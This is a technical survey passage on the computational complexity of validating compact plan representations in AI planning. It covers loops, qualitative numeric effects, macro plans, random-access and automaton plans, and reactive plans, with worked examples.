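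Without monotonicity the problem becomes undecidable again, even for a single loop with shortcuts, so limiting nesting is not enough to make loops easy to validate. Srivastava and colleagues prove the undecidability by rewriting an arbitrary abacus program as one big loop. For each point in the original program they add a counter that serves as a flag, set to 1 if the program has reached that point and 0 otherwise. Each pass finds the flag that is 1, resets it to 0, carries out one instruction and sets the flag for the next point to 1. The loop isn't monotone because flags increase in some cycles and decrease in others.

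Branches can also depend on events that the agent doesn't control, and then the order of the cycles matters as well as their number. In one of the paper's examples, branch A lowers a counter by 5 and then raises it by 1, while branch B lowers it by 3 and then raises it by 2. Two passes through A and three through B lower the counter by 11 in total. But a start value of 11 is too low, because each pass lowers the counter before raising it, and the last pass would take it below zero. The run needs a start value of at least 12 if A comes last and 13 if B does.

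Srivastava and colleagues compute a condition that is safe for every order, which is 13 here. It may exclude start values from which some orders work. If the environment chooses the branches, a validator should use this condition because the plan has to work in every order, much as a valid partially ordered plan has to work in every ordering.

A delivery plan from the 2012 paper illustrates such a condition. One truck brings servers to a junction, and a second truck picks them up there and delivers each with a monitor. This plan works exactly when there are as many servers as monitors. In a harder version, servers left at the junction may get lost, in which case the second truck fetches another. Servers may also be heavy, which calls for a forklift. The plan's loop splits into eight cycles, four of which use up an extra server. The number of servers must therefore equal the number of monitors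 plus the number of losses, so with six monitors and two losses the plan needs eight servers. Nobody knows the number of losses in advance, so the validator can only report how many losses a given stock allows for, rather than a plain yes or no.

The researchers' program took between 0.00 and 0.06 seconds to compute the conditions for each of ten plans, most of them from earlier papers, on a 2.5 GHz dual-core computer. The delivery plan with losses took longest. For a plan that crosses a rectangular grid from corner to corner by alternating steps west and south, the program correctly found that the grid must be square. For the accumulator plan, it found that k − 1 passes are needed, which holds for every k. These plans are all small, so the times don't show how often the exponential cases occur. The program reports failure if a loop falls outside the classes it can analyse.

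### Effects of unknown size

Deciding whether a plan terminates becomes easier if the validator has less information about what actions do. *Qualitative Numeric Planning* (Srivastava, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2011) studies actions that raise or lower a quantity by an unknown amount, as when a robot shovels snow. Plans and goals can refer only to whether a quantity is zero. The paper assumes that each decrease either is at least some fixed positive amount or takes the quantity to zero. Without this assumption, a robot could shovel half of the remaining snow every time and never finish.

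Suppose x is 10, y is 5 and the goal is x = 0. Action a lowers x and raises y, but requires y to be zero. Action b lowers y. The plan is to do b while y is positive, then a, and to repeat this until x is zero. Their termination test, the Sieve algorithm, treats all positive values alike, which leaves four combinations of "zero" and "positive". It draws a graph of the possible transitions between them and then proceeds as follows:

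1. Find each group of states among which the plan can cycle.
2. Within a group, remove every transition that lowers a quantity which no remaining transition in the group raises. The plan can't use such a transition infinitely often.
3. If no cycles remain, the plan always ends. If a group still has a cycle and no transition can be removed, the plan may run forever. Otherwise repeat the procedure on the groups that remain.

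In the example, a lowers x and nothing raises it, so the algorithm removes the transitions for a. The only remaining cycle repeats b, which lowers y. Since only a raised y, the algorithm can now remove this cycle too, and the plan always ends. If b also raised x, both quantities would rise as well as fall, and the algorithm would report that the plan may run forever. That report would be correct, because a and b could alternate forever, each reversing the other's changes.

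Validating the plan also requires checking that it can stop only in goal states. Both checks take time polynomial in the number of combinations of "zero" and "positive". For n quantities there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is exponential in n but finite, whereas there are infinitely many numeric states.

*Tractability of Planning with Loops* (Srivastava, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2015) extended the test to conditions such as "at least 5 units of ore" and compared three assumptions about the effects of an action that raises a quantity.

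| Effect of the action | Can an algorithm decide whether the plan always ends? |
|---|---|
| adds exactly 1 | not in general: it is the halting problem |
| adds an unknown amount, at least some fixed minimum | yes, with the extended Sieve algorithm |
| adds 1 or nothing | yes, trivially: a plan with a loop may always run forever |

A positive answer from the extended algorithm is also correct for steps of exactly 1, but a negative answer may not be. One plan in the paper repeats three actions, two that raise x by 1 and one that lowers it by 1. The loop continues only while x is between 1 and 5. Each round raises x by 1 overall, so the loop ends within four rounds. The algorithm can't prove that it ends, because x both rises and falls during the loop. That answer would be correct if the amounts were unknown, since the single decrease could cancel both increases. Exact arithmetic lets a plan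 use its counters as memory, which makes the general problem undecidable.

Where actions can fail to have any effect, researchers often settle for a weaker requirement. They call a plan strong cyclic if, from every state it can reach, it has some way to go on to the goal. A validator can check this by looking for paths in a finite graph. Srivastava and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a mining robot that needs ore and coal at the same time to make iron. When the robot has only one of them, one plan sells that material and mines both again, while another mines the missing material. Both plans are strong cyclic, but under the first the robot could mine and sell forever.

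Belle finds that when actions are noisy, Levesque's definition requires only that one correct run exist, which is too weak for a robot whose actions may fail. He proposes separate criteria for reaching the goal and for stopping, some of them probabilistic, and proves that in some domains no plan can be certain to reach the goal. He doesn't recommend any single criterion, so the user of a validator for noisy domains has to specify which one to apply.

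### Generalized plans and tests on samples

Many systems test a generalized plan only on some of the tasks it is meant to solve. Segovia-Aguas and colleagues translate a finite set of tasks into one larger planning task, in which the planner writes a controller and executes it on every task in the set, so any solution is a controller that works for the whole set. In one example, the controller walks through a linked list, a chain of items in which each points to the next, and marks each item as visited until it reaches the end. This clearly works for lists of any length, but the planner checks it only on the lists in the input.

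Passing tests on a sample of task sizes, however large the sample, can't establish that a plan is valid for all sizes. For example, take any program with two counters that start at zero, and a family of tasks numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In task N the agent has N tokens and two boxes whose contents represent the counters, with N spare objects for each counter. The plan simulates the program and discards one token before each step. If the tokens run out, the plan makes the goal true and stops. If the simulated program stops before that, the plan stops with the goal false.

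Every task in this family is finite, and a validator can check the plan on task N in about N steps. But the plan is valid for the whole family exactly when the simulated program never stops, which no algorithm can decide in general. If the program stops after a million steps, the plan passes roughly the first million tests and fails all later ones. No algorithm can take an arbitrary plan and calculate how many tests would be enough, because running that many would solve the halting problem.

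Examples can still be useful for finding a plan if a separate check follows. Srivastava and colleagues generate plans for single tasks with an ordinary planner, merge them into one plan with loops, and check that the merged plan terminates even when the sizes of its actions' effects are unknown. Their test problems needed one to six example plans on average, and each problem took at most a second in total. The method also produced a plan for a PR2, a two-armed household robot, to carry an unknown number of clothes to a washing machine. Within the model, the check covers any number of clothes.

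For some families of problems, a finite number of tests does prove that a plan works in all of the infinitely many cases. *A Correctness Result for Reasoning About One-Dimensional Planning Problems* (Hu and Levesque, 2011) proved this for a class of problems in which a single number, such as the thickness of the tree, can be arbitrarily large. Hu and Levesque also built a planner that generates provably correct plans for that class.

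In a simple case, a limited number of tests can show that a plan works for every starting number. Suppose the plan can only subtract 1 from the number and test whether it is zero, and everything else in the task and the plan has F possible combinations of values. While the number is positive, its size does not affect what the plan does, so every starting number leads through the same sequence of combinations until it reaches zero. There are only F combinations, so the sequence soon begins to repeat, and a large starting number reaches zero in the same combination as some smaller one. If the plan works for every number from 0 to F, it therefore works for all numbers. For a controller with four control states and three true-or-false variables, F is 32, so 33 tests are enough.

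## Macro plans, 2008 to 2012

A macro plan is a set of definitions, each of which gives a name to a sequence of actions and other names. One name, the root, stands for the whole plan. No definition may refer to itself, directly or through others, so replacing names with their definitions always ends in a plain list of actions. A plan with loops is short because it repeats actions until a test succeeds. A macro plan can also repeat actions, but it contains no tests, so it determines exactly one list.

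The plan for the binary counter has a very short macro form. To count through k bits, an agent counts through the lower k − 1 bits, carries into bit k, and counts through the lower bits again:

- M₁ = a₁
- Mₖ = Mₖ₋₁ aₖ Mₖ₋₁

M₂ is a₁ a₂ a₁, and M₃ is the seven-action plan for three bits. Each macro expands to one more than twice as many actions as the previous macro, so 30 definitions, with 88 symbols in total on their right-hand sides, expand to 1,073,741,823 actions.

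Planners have long used macros to speed up search by treating a useful sequence of actions as one extra action. Bäckström and Jonsson studied macros as a way to represent plans. They point out that a macro plan is a compressed grammar, a set of rewriting rules that generates exactly one string. Computer scientists also call such grammars straight-line programs and use them to compress text and log files, so some methods for compressed strings also work for plans.

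### Validation without expansion

Bäckström and colleagues proved in 2012 that a validator can check a macro plan for a STRIPS task in polynomial time, measured against the short text and the task. The validator never expands the plan. It summarises each macro as if it were a single action, with one precondition and one effect. When sequence v follows sequence u, the rules for the combined sequence are:

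- **Precondition:** everything u requires, plus whatever v requires that u's effect doesn't already provide.
- **Effect:** everything v sets, plus whatever u sets that v leaves alone.
- **Consistency:** u and v are both consistent, and no effect of u contradicts a requirement of v.

The paper gives the rules for adding one action to a sequence, and joining two sequences works the same way. An agent can execute a sequence from a given state exactly when the sequence is consistent and the state satisfies the sequence's cumulative precondition. The final state is then the starting state with the cumulative effect written over it.

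For the counter, the validator starts with the single actions and works upwards:

| Sequence | Requires | Sets |
|---|---|---|
| M₁ = a₁ | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 |
| a₂ | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
| M₁ a₂ | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 |
| M₂ = M₁ a₂ M₁ | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0 | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 |

In the third row, M₁ sets x₁ to 1, as a₂ requires, so only x₂ = 0 is added to the precondition. In the fourth row, a₂ has reset x₁ to 0, as the second copy of M₁ requires.

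The same steps work for every k. Suppose Mₖ₋₁ requires its k − 1 bits to be false and makes them all true. Action aₖ requires those bits to be true and bit k to be false, then makes bit k true and the lower bits false. The second copy of Mₖ₋₁ can then run and make the lower bits true again. So Mₖ requires k false bits and makes them all true, and M₃₀ solves the thirty-bit task. To verify this, the validator joins two sequences 58 times. It needs 98 joins for the fifty-bit counter, whose written-out list would take decades to check.

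The same calculation reveals mistakes. If M₃ is defined as M₂ a₂ M₂, the first M₂ makes x₂ true but a₂ requires it to be false, so M₃ and every macro that contains it are inconsistent. If M₃₀ is defined as M₂₉ a₃₀ M₂₈, every action is applicable but bit 29 ends up false. A simulation would execute 805,306,367 actions before finding this error, whereas the macro validator finds it by comparing one cumulative effect with the goal. Some conflicts appear only in the precondition. If u requires a variable to be true and doesn't change it, and v requires it to be false, the cumulative precondition includes both values and no start state satisfies it.

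The summaries stay small because a STRIPS action always assigns the same values. Only the last assignment to a variable affects the final state, so a cumulative effect assigns each variable at most once, however long the sequence. The summary is also the same wherever the macro occurs, so the validator computes it only once. A macro plan can therefore be exponentially shorter than its list of actions and still be easy to check.

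### Macros with conditional effects

The proof by Bäckström and colleagues assumes that effects are unconditional. The following derivation, which does not come from a published paper, shows that validating macro plans becomes PSPACE-complete when actions can have conditional effects.

A deterministic Turing machine with a limited number of tape cells can be described with true-or-false variables, as Bylander did. The variables record the symbol in each cell, the machine's position and its control state. The task has a single action, "step", which has no precondition and has one conditional effect for every combination of cell, control state and symbol. If the machine is at that cell, in that state and reading that symbol, it writes, moves and changes state according to its transition table. At most one of these conditions holds at any time, so each execution of "step" advances the machine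 by exactly one step, or changes nothing if the machine has halted.

The plan repeats this action by doubling:

- D₀ = step
- Dₖ = Dₖ₋₁ Dₖ₋₁

The plan Dₖ executes "step" 2ᵏ times. The goal is for the machine to be in its accepting state. A machine with at most 2ᵏ configurations either accepts within 2ᵏ steps or never does, because a running machine that returns to an earlier configuration cycles forever. Dₖ is therefore valid exactly when the machine accepts.

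With 100 cells, two symbols and ten control states, "step" has 2,000 conditional effects. The machine has 1,000 · 2¹⁰⁰ configurations, which is fewer than 2¹¹⁰, so 111 definitions are enough. The task and the plan grow only polynomially with the machine's memory. Deciding whether a machine with polynomial memory accepts its input is as hard as any problem in PSPACE, so validating macro plans is too. Validation is also in PSPACE, because a validator can execute the plan while storing only the current state and its place in each unfinished macro.

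Validation is hard here because the plan combines compression with conditional effects. A validator can simulate an uncompressed list of actions with conditional effects in polynomial time, and it can summarise macros whose actions have no conditional effects. With conditional effects, a macro's result depends on its starting state. After one step of the machine, a cell's content depends on the previous contents of that cell and its two neighbours. After two steps it can depend on five cells, and after a few more doublings of the number of steps, on the whole tape. A table of the macro's results with one row for each possible starting state would have exponentially many rows.

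The same construction doesn't work with plain STRIPS actions. In Bylander's encoding, an accepting run of t steps becomes a plan of 3t + 1 actions, but which actions these are depends on the symbols the machine reads, so whoever writes the plan has to know the run in advance. With conditional effects, the plan is the same whatever the machine does, and the validator has to compute the run.

A validator can still save work on some macro plans with conditional effects by storing the state each macro produces and reusing it if the same macro starts from the same state again. This is efficient if each macro starts in only a few different states during the plan, but it doesn't help with a long execution that never repeats a state.

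### Questions about the whole execution

A plan can reach its goal and still pass through a state that a reviewer would forbid. Ordinary validation can check the rule "variable v is never true" if the reviewer adds v = 0 to the precondition of every action and to the goal. The preconditions check every state except the last, and the goal checks the last, so a valid plan for the changed task keeps v false throughout.

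The rule "The arm is never extended while the robot is driving" takes a little more work to check, because it forbids a combination of values rather than either value alone. For each macro, the validator can keep a table with one row for each of the four combinations of starting values of "extended" and "driving". Each row records the final combination and whether the forbidden one occurred along the way. To join two macros, the validator looks up the final combination from each row of the first table in the second table. A rule about j variables needs 2ʲ rows, so this works well when j is small.

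This method doesn't work for rules about many variables at once, and probably no efficient method exists for them. The counter's plan passes through all 2ⁿ states, so the rule "formula F is true in every state of the run" holds for this plan exactly when F is true under all assignments of values. Deciding that is coNP-complete. Checking even a simple "always" rule can therefore be hard for a plan that is easy to validate.

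Some numerical questions about macros are easy to answer. The length of a macro is the sum of the lengths of its parts, so a reviewer can calculate that M₃₀ takes 34 years at one action per second without running the plan. If each action uses or adds a fixed amount of battery charge, the validator can store just the total change and the lowest point for each macro. For example, a macro that lowers the charge by 5 and then raises it by 1 has a total change of −4 and a lowest point of −5. Doubling it twenty times gives a total change of −4,194,304 and a lowest point one unit below that, so the battery needs 4,194,305 units at the start.

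Reviewers may also have rules about the order of events. Software engineers check such rules on compressed logs, and Zhang, Mathur and Viswanathan (2021), in *Checking LTL[F,G,X] on Compressed Traces in Polynomial Time*, give an example from Java. A program that goes through a collection should call "hasNext" to check whether any elements remain before each call to "next", which fetches one. In their example, the program breaks this rule but still passes a unit test. It would crash if the element the test asks it to skip were the last one.

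The log has 256 events: 65 pairs of "hasNext, next", then a "next" without its check, then 62 more pairs and a final "hasNext". A grammar with 15 rules describes it. The check only has to remember which event came last. Writing A₆₅ and A₆₂ for the repeated pairs and B for everything after the first 65 pairs, the validator obtains this table:

| Part of the log | If it starts after "next", or at the beginning | If it starts after "hasNext" |
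|---|---|---|
| hasNext | ends after "hasNext" | ends after "hasNext" |
| next | violation | ends after "next" |
| A₆₂ or A₆₅ | ends after "next" | ends after "next" |
| B = next A₆₂ hasNext | violation | ends after "hasNext" |

The log begins with A₆₅, which ends after "next", so B starts in the column where it causes a violation.

This method works for every rule that a finite automaton can check, in time roughly proportional to the size of the grammar times the number of automaton states. But a short rule can need a very large automaton. Engineers often write rules in linear temporal logic, which combines conditions on events with "next", "eventually", "always" and "until". A formula of length n in this logic can need a deterministic automaton with around 2 to the power 2ⁿ states. Zhang and colleagues credit Nicolas Markey and Philippe Schnoebelen with the proof that checking arbitrary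 formulas on compressed sequences is PSPACE-hard. Markey and Schnoebelen had also reported earlier, in *Model Checking a Path (Preliminary Report)* (2003), that compressed paths can be checked efficiently. The two results are consistent because the automaton for any fixed formula has a fixed size, and the hardness comes from letting the formula grow.

Zhang and colleagues found a polynomial method for formulas without "until", which reads the sequence backwards. "Eventually p" then changes its value at most once, because it becomes true at the last occurrence of p and stays true at all earlier points. "Always p" likewise can only change from true to false. The automaton still has exponentially many states, but a run visits few of them, and the validator computes table entries only for those. By their estimate, the restricted logic covers about 80% of 555 specifications from an earlier survey.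 In tests on large logs from open-source Java projects, the grammars were on average more than 600 times shorter than the logs, and checking them directly was 34 times faster on average. Their formulas refer to events, which in a plan are actions, so the result doesn't contradict the coNP-hardness of "always F" for conditions on the state.

Richer notations for rules make the check even harder. In Lohrey's *Compressed Membership Problems for Regular Expressions and Hierarchical Automata*, the check is PSPACE-complete for regular expressions, a common notation for text patterns, if they can also require several patterns to match at once. *Word Problems on Compressed Words* proves PSPACE-completeness even for a single fixed rule that requires a stack to check, so a long formula isn't the only possible source of difficulty.

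### Tasks with short macro plans

Validation in polynomial time helps only if a short macro plan exists and a planner can find it. Giménez and Jonsson (2008), in *The Complexity of Planning Problems With Simple Causal Graphs*, showed that both conditions hold for a class of tasks called 3S. The shortest plan for such a task can be exponentially long, but an algorithm can generate a macro plan for it in polynomial time.

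Jonsson (2009), in *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning*, extended the approach to further classes. He describes tasks by their causal graphs, which have an arrow from variable w to variable v if some action that changes v also requires or changes w. His algorithm applies when these dependencies contain no cycles and, after one removes redundant arrows, form a tree that leads towards a single variable. It starts with the variables that depend on no others and works towards that one:

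1. For the current variable, work out which values of it and the variables it depends on later actions or the goal may need.
2. Find the shortest sequences that lead from one such combination of values to another, and store each as a macro.
3. Use these macros as ready-made actions for the next variable.

In the Towers of Hanoi, each disc is a variable whose value is its peg. Moving disc i from peg A to peg B requires all smaller discs to be on peg C. So to move the i smallest discs from A to B, an agent moves the i − 1 smaller ones to C, moves disc i to B, and then moves the smaller ones from C to B. The algorithm stores nine macros for each disc, one for every pair of starting and final pegs, and three are empty because the two pegs are the same. With 64 discs, 384 non-empty macros are enough to represent a plan of about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves.

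Jonsson proved that the algorithm finds a shortest plan for any task in this class whenever a plan exists. It can take exponential time, because the number of combinations in step 1 can grow exponentially. It takes polynomial time if, for example, every action that changes a variable specifies the values of that variable and of all the variables it depends on, as in the Towers of Hanoi. Variants of the algorithm solve two standard test domains: Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms, and Logistics, in which trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages.

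Bäckström and Jonsson think these classes may be too narrow to be of much practical use, but they also value macro plans because people can understand them. In *Limits for Compact Representations of Plans* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2011), they argue that a planner would be more intelligent if it output the recursive scheme for the Towers of Hanoi instead of listing the moves. They make the same point about fast hardware and software, where a check may produce an exponentially long sequence of steps that leads to a forbidden state. An engineer can hardly analyse such a sequence, but repeated patterns in it may explain what goes wrong.

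### Long plans that macros cannot shorten

The counting argument for the modified counter doesn't settle whether every solvable STRIPS task has at least one plan with a short macro form, since a planner could pick one of the few plans that have a short text.

Bäckström and Jonsson proved that the answer is no unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes that starts with NP and coNP and continues with classes such as Π₂ᵖ, adding one more alternation of "for every" and "there is" at each level. It collapses if, from some level on, further alternations add no harder problems. Most complexity theorists believe it doesn't collapse, but nobody has proved this.

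Their proof constructs, for every n, a task whose only plan goes through all logical formulas with n variables. Each formula is a set of clauses such as "x or y or not z". For each formula, the plan checks every clause under all 2ⁿ assignments of values, then contains one of two actions, depending on whether some assignment satisfied the formula. The part of the plan for each formula has the same length, so one can calculate the position of each of these actions.

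With three variables, there are eight clauses that mention three different variables, and so 256 formulas. Each formula takes 91 actions, and the verdict on formula number i, counting from zero, is action 91i + 90. With ten variables, there are 960 such clauses and 2⁹⁶⁰ formulas, but the planning task has fewer than 2,000 variables.

A short macro plan for this task would be a short answer book, in which one could look up in polynomial time whether a given formula with n variables can be satisfied. To find the action at a given position, one computes the expanded length of every macro and then descends from the root, at each step entering the part that contains the position. In M₃₀, for example, action number 536,870,912 is a₃₀, because the first copy of M₂₉ has 536,870,911 actions. Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy collapses if a short answer book exists for every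 n, even if nobody knows how to write the books.

Macro plans can be validated in polynomial time, so the general argument about short plans that are easy to validate applies to them. If NP and PSPACE differ, some solvable tasks have no macro plan of polynomial size. This is the same limit as before under a weaker assumption, because the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if NP and PSPACE were equal.

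Even if short macro plans always existed, no algorithm could write them in polynomial time for all solvable tasks unless P = NP. Bäckström and Jonsson prove this with another family of tasks, one for each formula. The agent's first action must commit it to showing that the formula is satisfiable or that it is unsatisfiable, and it can reach the goal only if it commits to the correct answer. Every task has a plan, and the plan's first action shows whether the formula is satisfiable. A planner that wrote a macro plan for each task in polynomial time would therefore solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time.

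They also rule out a general speed-up from macros that a planner keeps and reuses. Suppose a planner has a file of macros for a given set of variables and actions, and uses it for every start state and goal. If files of polynomial size always enabled planners to decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists, the polynomial hierarchy would again collapse. In practice, adding macros speeds up planning in some domains but slows it down in others because the planner has to consider each macro as another action.

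## Random-access plans, automata and reactive plans, 2000 to 2014

A reader of a macro plan can find the action at any position without expanding the plan. Bäckström and Jonsson based a more general format, the random-access plan, on this property. A random-access plan is a program that takes a position i and returns the i-th action of the plan, or a special symbol if i is beyond the end of the plan. The program must run in polynomial time, and its size must be polynomial in the size of the planning task.

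For the binary counter, such a program needs only one rule: at position i, return aₖ, where 2ᵏ⁻¹ is the largest power of 2 that divides i. Position 12 is divisible by 4 but not by 8, so the action there is a₃. The rule is still quick to apply for the fifty-bit counter, whose positions have up to 16 digits.

Adding a look-up procedure to a macro plan turns it into a random-access plan. But a random-access plan can be any program that quickly returns any requested action, so it may have no named parts for a validator to summarise.

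### Validating random-access plans

Bäckström and colleagues proved in 2012 that validating random-access plans is Π₂ᵖ-complete. To show that the problem belongs to Π₂ᵖ, they look at how a plan can fail. Take the first action that isn't applicable, at position j. It needs some variable v to have a value that v doesn't have. If an earlier action gave v the wrong value, at position i, then no action between i and j corrected it. A plan is therefore valid exactly when the following holds:

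*For every variable v and all positions i < j such that action i gives v the opposite of the value that action j needs, there is a position k between i and j whose action gives v the needed value.*

This condition also covers the start state and the goal if they are treated as two extra actions, one before the plan that gives every variable its starting value and one after the plan that has the goal as its precondition. The validator can find the end of the plan by binary search, because the program reports when a position is too large.

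The condition has the form "for every x there is a y" that defines Π₂ᵖ. Positions can be exponentially large, but they have only polynomially many digits, and checking one choice of v, i, j and k takes three calls to the program. If the program might not return a proper action at every position, the validator has to check that too. This check is in coNP, so it doesn't raise the overall complexity.

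Chapman's rule for partially ordered plans has the same structure, with action i as the clobberer and action k as the white knight. A validator can go through all the steps of a partially ordered plan because the plan lists them, but in a random-access plan k may be any of exponentially many positions.

Even deciding whether a particular action occurs between two positions is NP-complete for random-access plans. A program can read the binary digits of a position i as values for the variables of a logical formula, and return "hit" if the formula is true and "miss" otherwise. Each answer is quick to compute, but deciding whether "hit" occurs anywhere means deciding whether the formula can be satisfied. Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson point out in *From Macro Plans to Automata Plans* that the same question takes only polynomial time for macro plans. A validator can find the macros that cover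 the interval and look at the actions they contain.

The proof of Π₂ᵖ-hardness uses formulas with two groups of variables, x and y. The question is whether, for every choice of values for x, there is a choice for y that makes the formula true. A simplified version of the construction needs a task with only one variable, ok, which is false at the start, and three actions:

- "hit" makes ok true;
- "miss" changes nothing;
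- "gate" requires ok to be true and makes it false.

Any final state satisfies the goal. The plan goes through all values of x. For each of them it goes through all values of y, with "hit" where the formula is true and "miss" where it is false, and then has one "gate". With one variable in each group, the plans for two formulas look like this:

| Position | Values | "x differs from y" | "x and y are both true" |
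|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x = 0, y = 0 | miss | miss |
| 2 | x = 0, y = 1 | hit | miss |
| 3 | end of x = 0 | gate: applicable | gate: not applicable |
| 4 | x = 1, y = 0 | hit | miss |
| 5 | x = 1, y = 1 | miss | hit |
| 6 | end of x = 1 | gate: applicable | gate: applicable if reached |

The first plan is valid because every x has a suitable y. The second fails at position 3 because no y works for x = 0. To return the action at position 5, the program calculates that each value of x takes up three positions, so position 5 belongs to x = 1 and y = 1, and it evaluates the formula once for these values. It never has to find a suitable y. That work falls to the validator, which has to establish that every "gate" has a "hit" before it in the same block. (The definition limits the program's size relative to the task. One can meet that limit by adding variables to the task that no action uses.)

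In the published version, the task also has variables for x, y and the clauses of the formula, and separate actions check the clauses one at a time. If x and y each contain 20 variables and the formula has 50 clauses, the task has 97 variables and the plan about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ actions.

If an algorithm could translate every random-access plan into a macro plan in polynomial time, a validator could translate first and then use the fast check for macros, so Π₂ᵖ would equal P. Unless Π₂ᵖ does equal P, random access makes some plans much shorter, or at least much easier to write, than macros do.

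### Automaton plans

Random-access plans are useful for comparing formats, but their definition doesn't specify how to write one. Bäckström and colleagues proposed automaton plans as a more structured format that goes beyond macros. An automaton plan is a set of finite automata that can output actions and calls to other automata. As with macros, the calls can't be circular. Each automaton also reads a string of parameters in order, branches based on them, and can copy them into the actions and calls it outputs.

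Parameters shorten the plan for the Towers of Hanoi. Automaton Mₙ moves the n smallest discs from peg a to peg b by way of peg c, and its output is

Mₙ[a b c] = Mₙ₋₁[a c b], Aₙ[a b], Mₙ₋₁[c b a],

where Aₙ[a b] is the action that moves disc n from a to b. M₁ outputs only A₁[a b]. To move two discs from peg 1 to peg 3, the plan starts with M₂[1 3 2]. This becomes M₁[1 2 3], A₂[1 3], M₁[2 3 1], and then the three moves A₁[1 2], A₂[1 3], A₁[2 3]. Because macros have no parameters, it takes 384 of them to do the work of 64 automata when there are 64 discs.

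Branching helps when similar jobs need slightly different actions. In the Logistics domain, one automaton delivers a package by truck. Its parameters include the truck's location, the package's location and the destination. If the truck and the package are in different places, the automaton first outputs an action that drives the truck to the package. It then outputs actions to load the package, drive to the destination and unload. This automaton, one for aeroplanes and a third that combines them are enough to write a plan for any Logistics task.

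An automaton's branches depend only on its parameters. It has no access to the state of the world, so the plan has to pass it the truck's location, and a wrong location makes the plan invalid. In another example, a robot carries keys across a grid and unlocks doors. The automaton for moving the robot needs a separate branch for every pair of locations because it can't read the robot's location from the state.

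An automaton plan represents exactly one sequence of actions, and a program can output the actions in order with polynomial delay between them. Finding the action at a given position is harder because an automaton's output can vary in length. The truck automaton, for example, outputs three or four actions depending on its parameters, which shifts the position of every later action. If each automaton always expands to the same number of actions, the look-up works as it does for macros. Whether the look-up can be done in polynomial time for all automaton plans is an open question.

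Bäckström and colleagues avoid this problem when they validate a plan. They calculate an upper limit on how many actions each automaton can produce, then pad every call to that limit with dummy actions, which do nothing. In their example, a plan with three actions grows to 1,728: the first action, 143 dummies, the second action, 11 dummies, the third action and 1,571 dummies. The padded plan is valid exactly when the original is, and the positions of its actions are easy to calculate, so a program can look up any action without writing out the dummies. This turns every automaton plan into a random-access plan with the same effect, so validating an automaton plan is in Π₂ᵖ.

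Validation is also Π₂ᵖ-hard, because automata can generate a plan similar to the one with "hit", "miss" and "gate". The automaton for the first variable calls the next one twice, first with 0 added to the parameter string and then with 1. Each following variable's automaton does the same, so the final strings cover all combinations of values. Other automata then read each string and output the right action for each clause. For 20 variables in each group and 50 clauses, 142 automata represent a plan of about 5.8 × 10¹³ actions.

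This construction depends on long parameter strings, which allow exponentially many different calls. A validator can treat each different call, with its parameters filled in, as a separate macro and compute its precondition and effect once. This turns the 64 automata for the Towers of Hanoi back into 384 macros, because three pegs can fill three parameters in six orders. The automaton that combines trucks and aeroplanes has 13 parameters, so a task with 100 objects allows 10²⁶ inputs. But a plan that delivers 50 packages calls it only 50 times, and the validator can ignore all other inputs. Automaton plans are therefore easy to validate as long as they make few different calls, even if they repeat those calls many times.

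Some plans have a short automaton form but no short macro form, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Bäckström and colleagues prove this with a task whose only plan tests every formula with n variables under every assignment. The task resembles the one without a short macro plan in Bäckström and Jonsson's earlier proof, but its plan does not end each formula's tests with an action showing whether the formula is satisfiable. The action after each assignment shows only whether that assignment satisfied the formula, which an automaton can compute from its parameters. With a short macro plan, a reader could quickly check whether the action for "satisfied" occurs anywhere in a formula's part of the plan. As in the earlier proof, the plan would then give a quick way to decide satisfiability for every formula with n variables.

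### Reactive plans

The plans described so far fix their actions regardless of the current state. A reactive plan is a rule or program that takes the current state as input and returns the next action. The agent carries out that action, then applies the plan to the new state. One reactive plan can therefore work from many start states, and the agent can continue after a disturbance without replanning.

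Marcel Schoppers proposed such plans in 1987 under the name "universal plans", which led to a debate with Matthew Ginsberg. Ginsberg argued, by counting the possible plans, that almost all interesting universal plans would take up far too much space. Schoppers replied that real planning problems have structure, which a planner can use to keep the plans small. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, point out that neither side had settled the matter formally. They require a reactive plan to return only applicable actions and to report success exactly in the goal states. They then ask whether every set of actions and goal has a reactive plan with three further properties:

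- it is compact, which means that its text and the memory it uses are polynomial in the size of the task;
- it is fast, which means that it returns each action in polynomial time;
- it is complete, which means that it reaches the goal from every state from which the goal is reachable.

The answer is no, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, by Jonsson and Backstrom, had already given the proof. It uses a single set of actions and a single goal for all formulas with n variables and three literals per clause. There are at most (2n)³ = 8n³ such clauses, and for each one the task has a variable that is true once the clause is ticked off. Two more variables for each variable of the formula record whether the agent has set it to true or to false. The agent can choose only one of these values, and it can tick off a clause once a chosen value satisfies that clause.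 The goal is to tick off every clause. In the start state for a given formula, the clauses that don't belong to the formula are already ticked off.

The agent can reach the goal exactly when the formula can be satisfied. No action makes a variable false, so no run has more than 8n³ + 2n actions, which is 8,020 for ten variables. Suppose a compact, fast and complete reactive plan existed for every n. We could then decide whether a formula with ten variables can be satisfied by starting the plan in the state for that formula and running it for at most 8,020 steps. The same compact plan would work for every formula of that size, so the polynomial hierarchy would collapse by Karp and Lipton's theorem.

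The obstacle here is that one text has to contain the right choices for exponentially many start states. Plan length isn't the problem, because each solvable start state can be solved by an ordinary list of at most 8n³ + 2n actions. Bäckström and colleagues conclude that, under the same assumption about the hierarchy, reactive plans and random-access plans are incomparable, meaning that each format can be compact where the other can't.

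Reactive plans are easy to construct if they need only two of the three properties. If the program may be exponentially long, it can be a table of the best action for every state, arranged as a tree so that looking up a state is fast. If the program may be slow, it can search for a shortest plan from the current state, using polynomial memory, and return that plan's first action. If the program needn't be complete, it can report failure in every state that isn't a goal state.

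The slow program has to find a shortest plan each time, because otherwise the agent may never reach the goal. Jonsson and Backstrom give an example with two variables, p and q, and the goal of making p true. One action makes p true, and two others switch q on and off. Suppose the search returns "switch q off, then make p true" when q is true, and "switch q on, then make p true" when q is false. Both plans are correct, but the agent carries out only the first action before searching again, so it switches q on and off forever.

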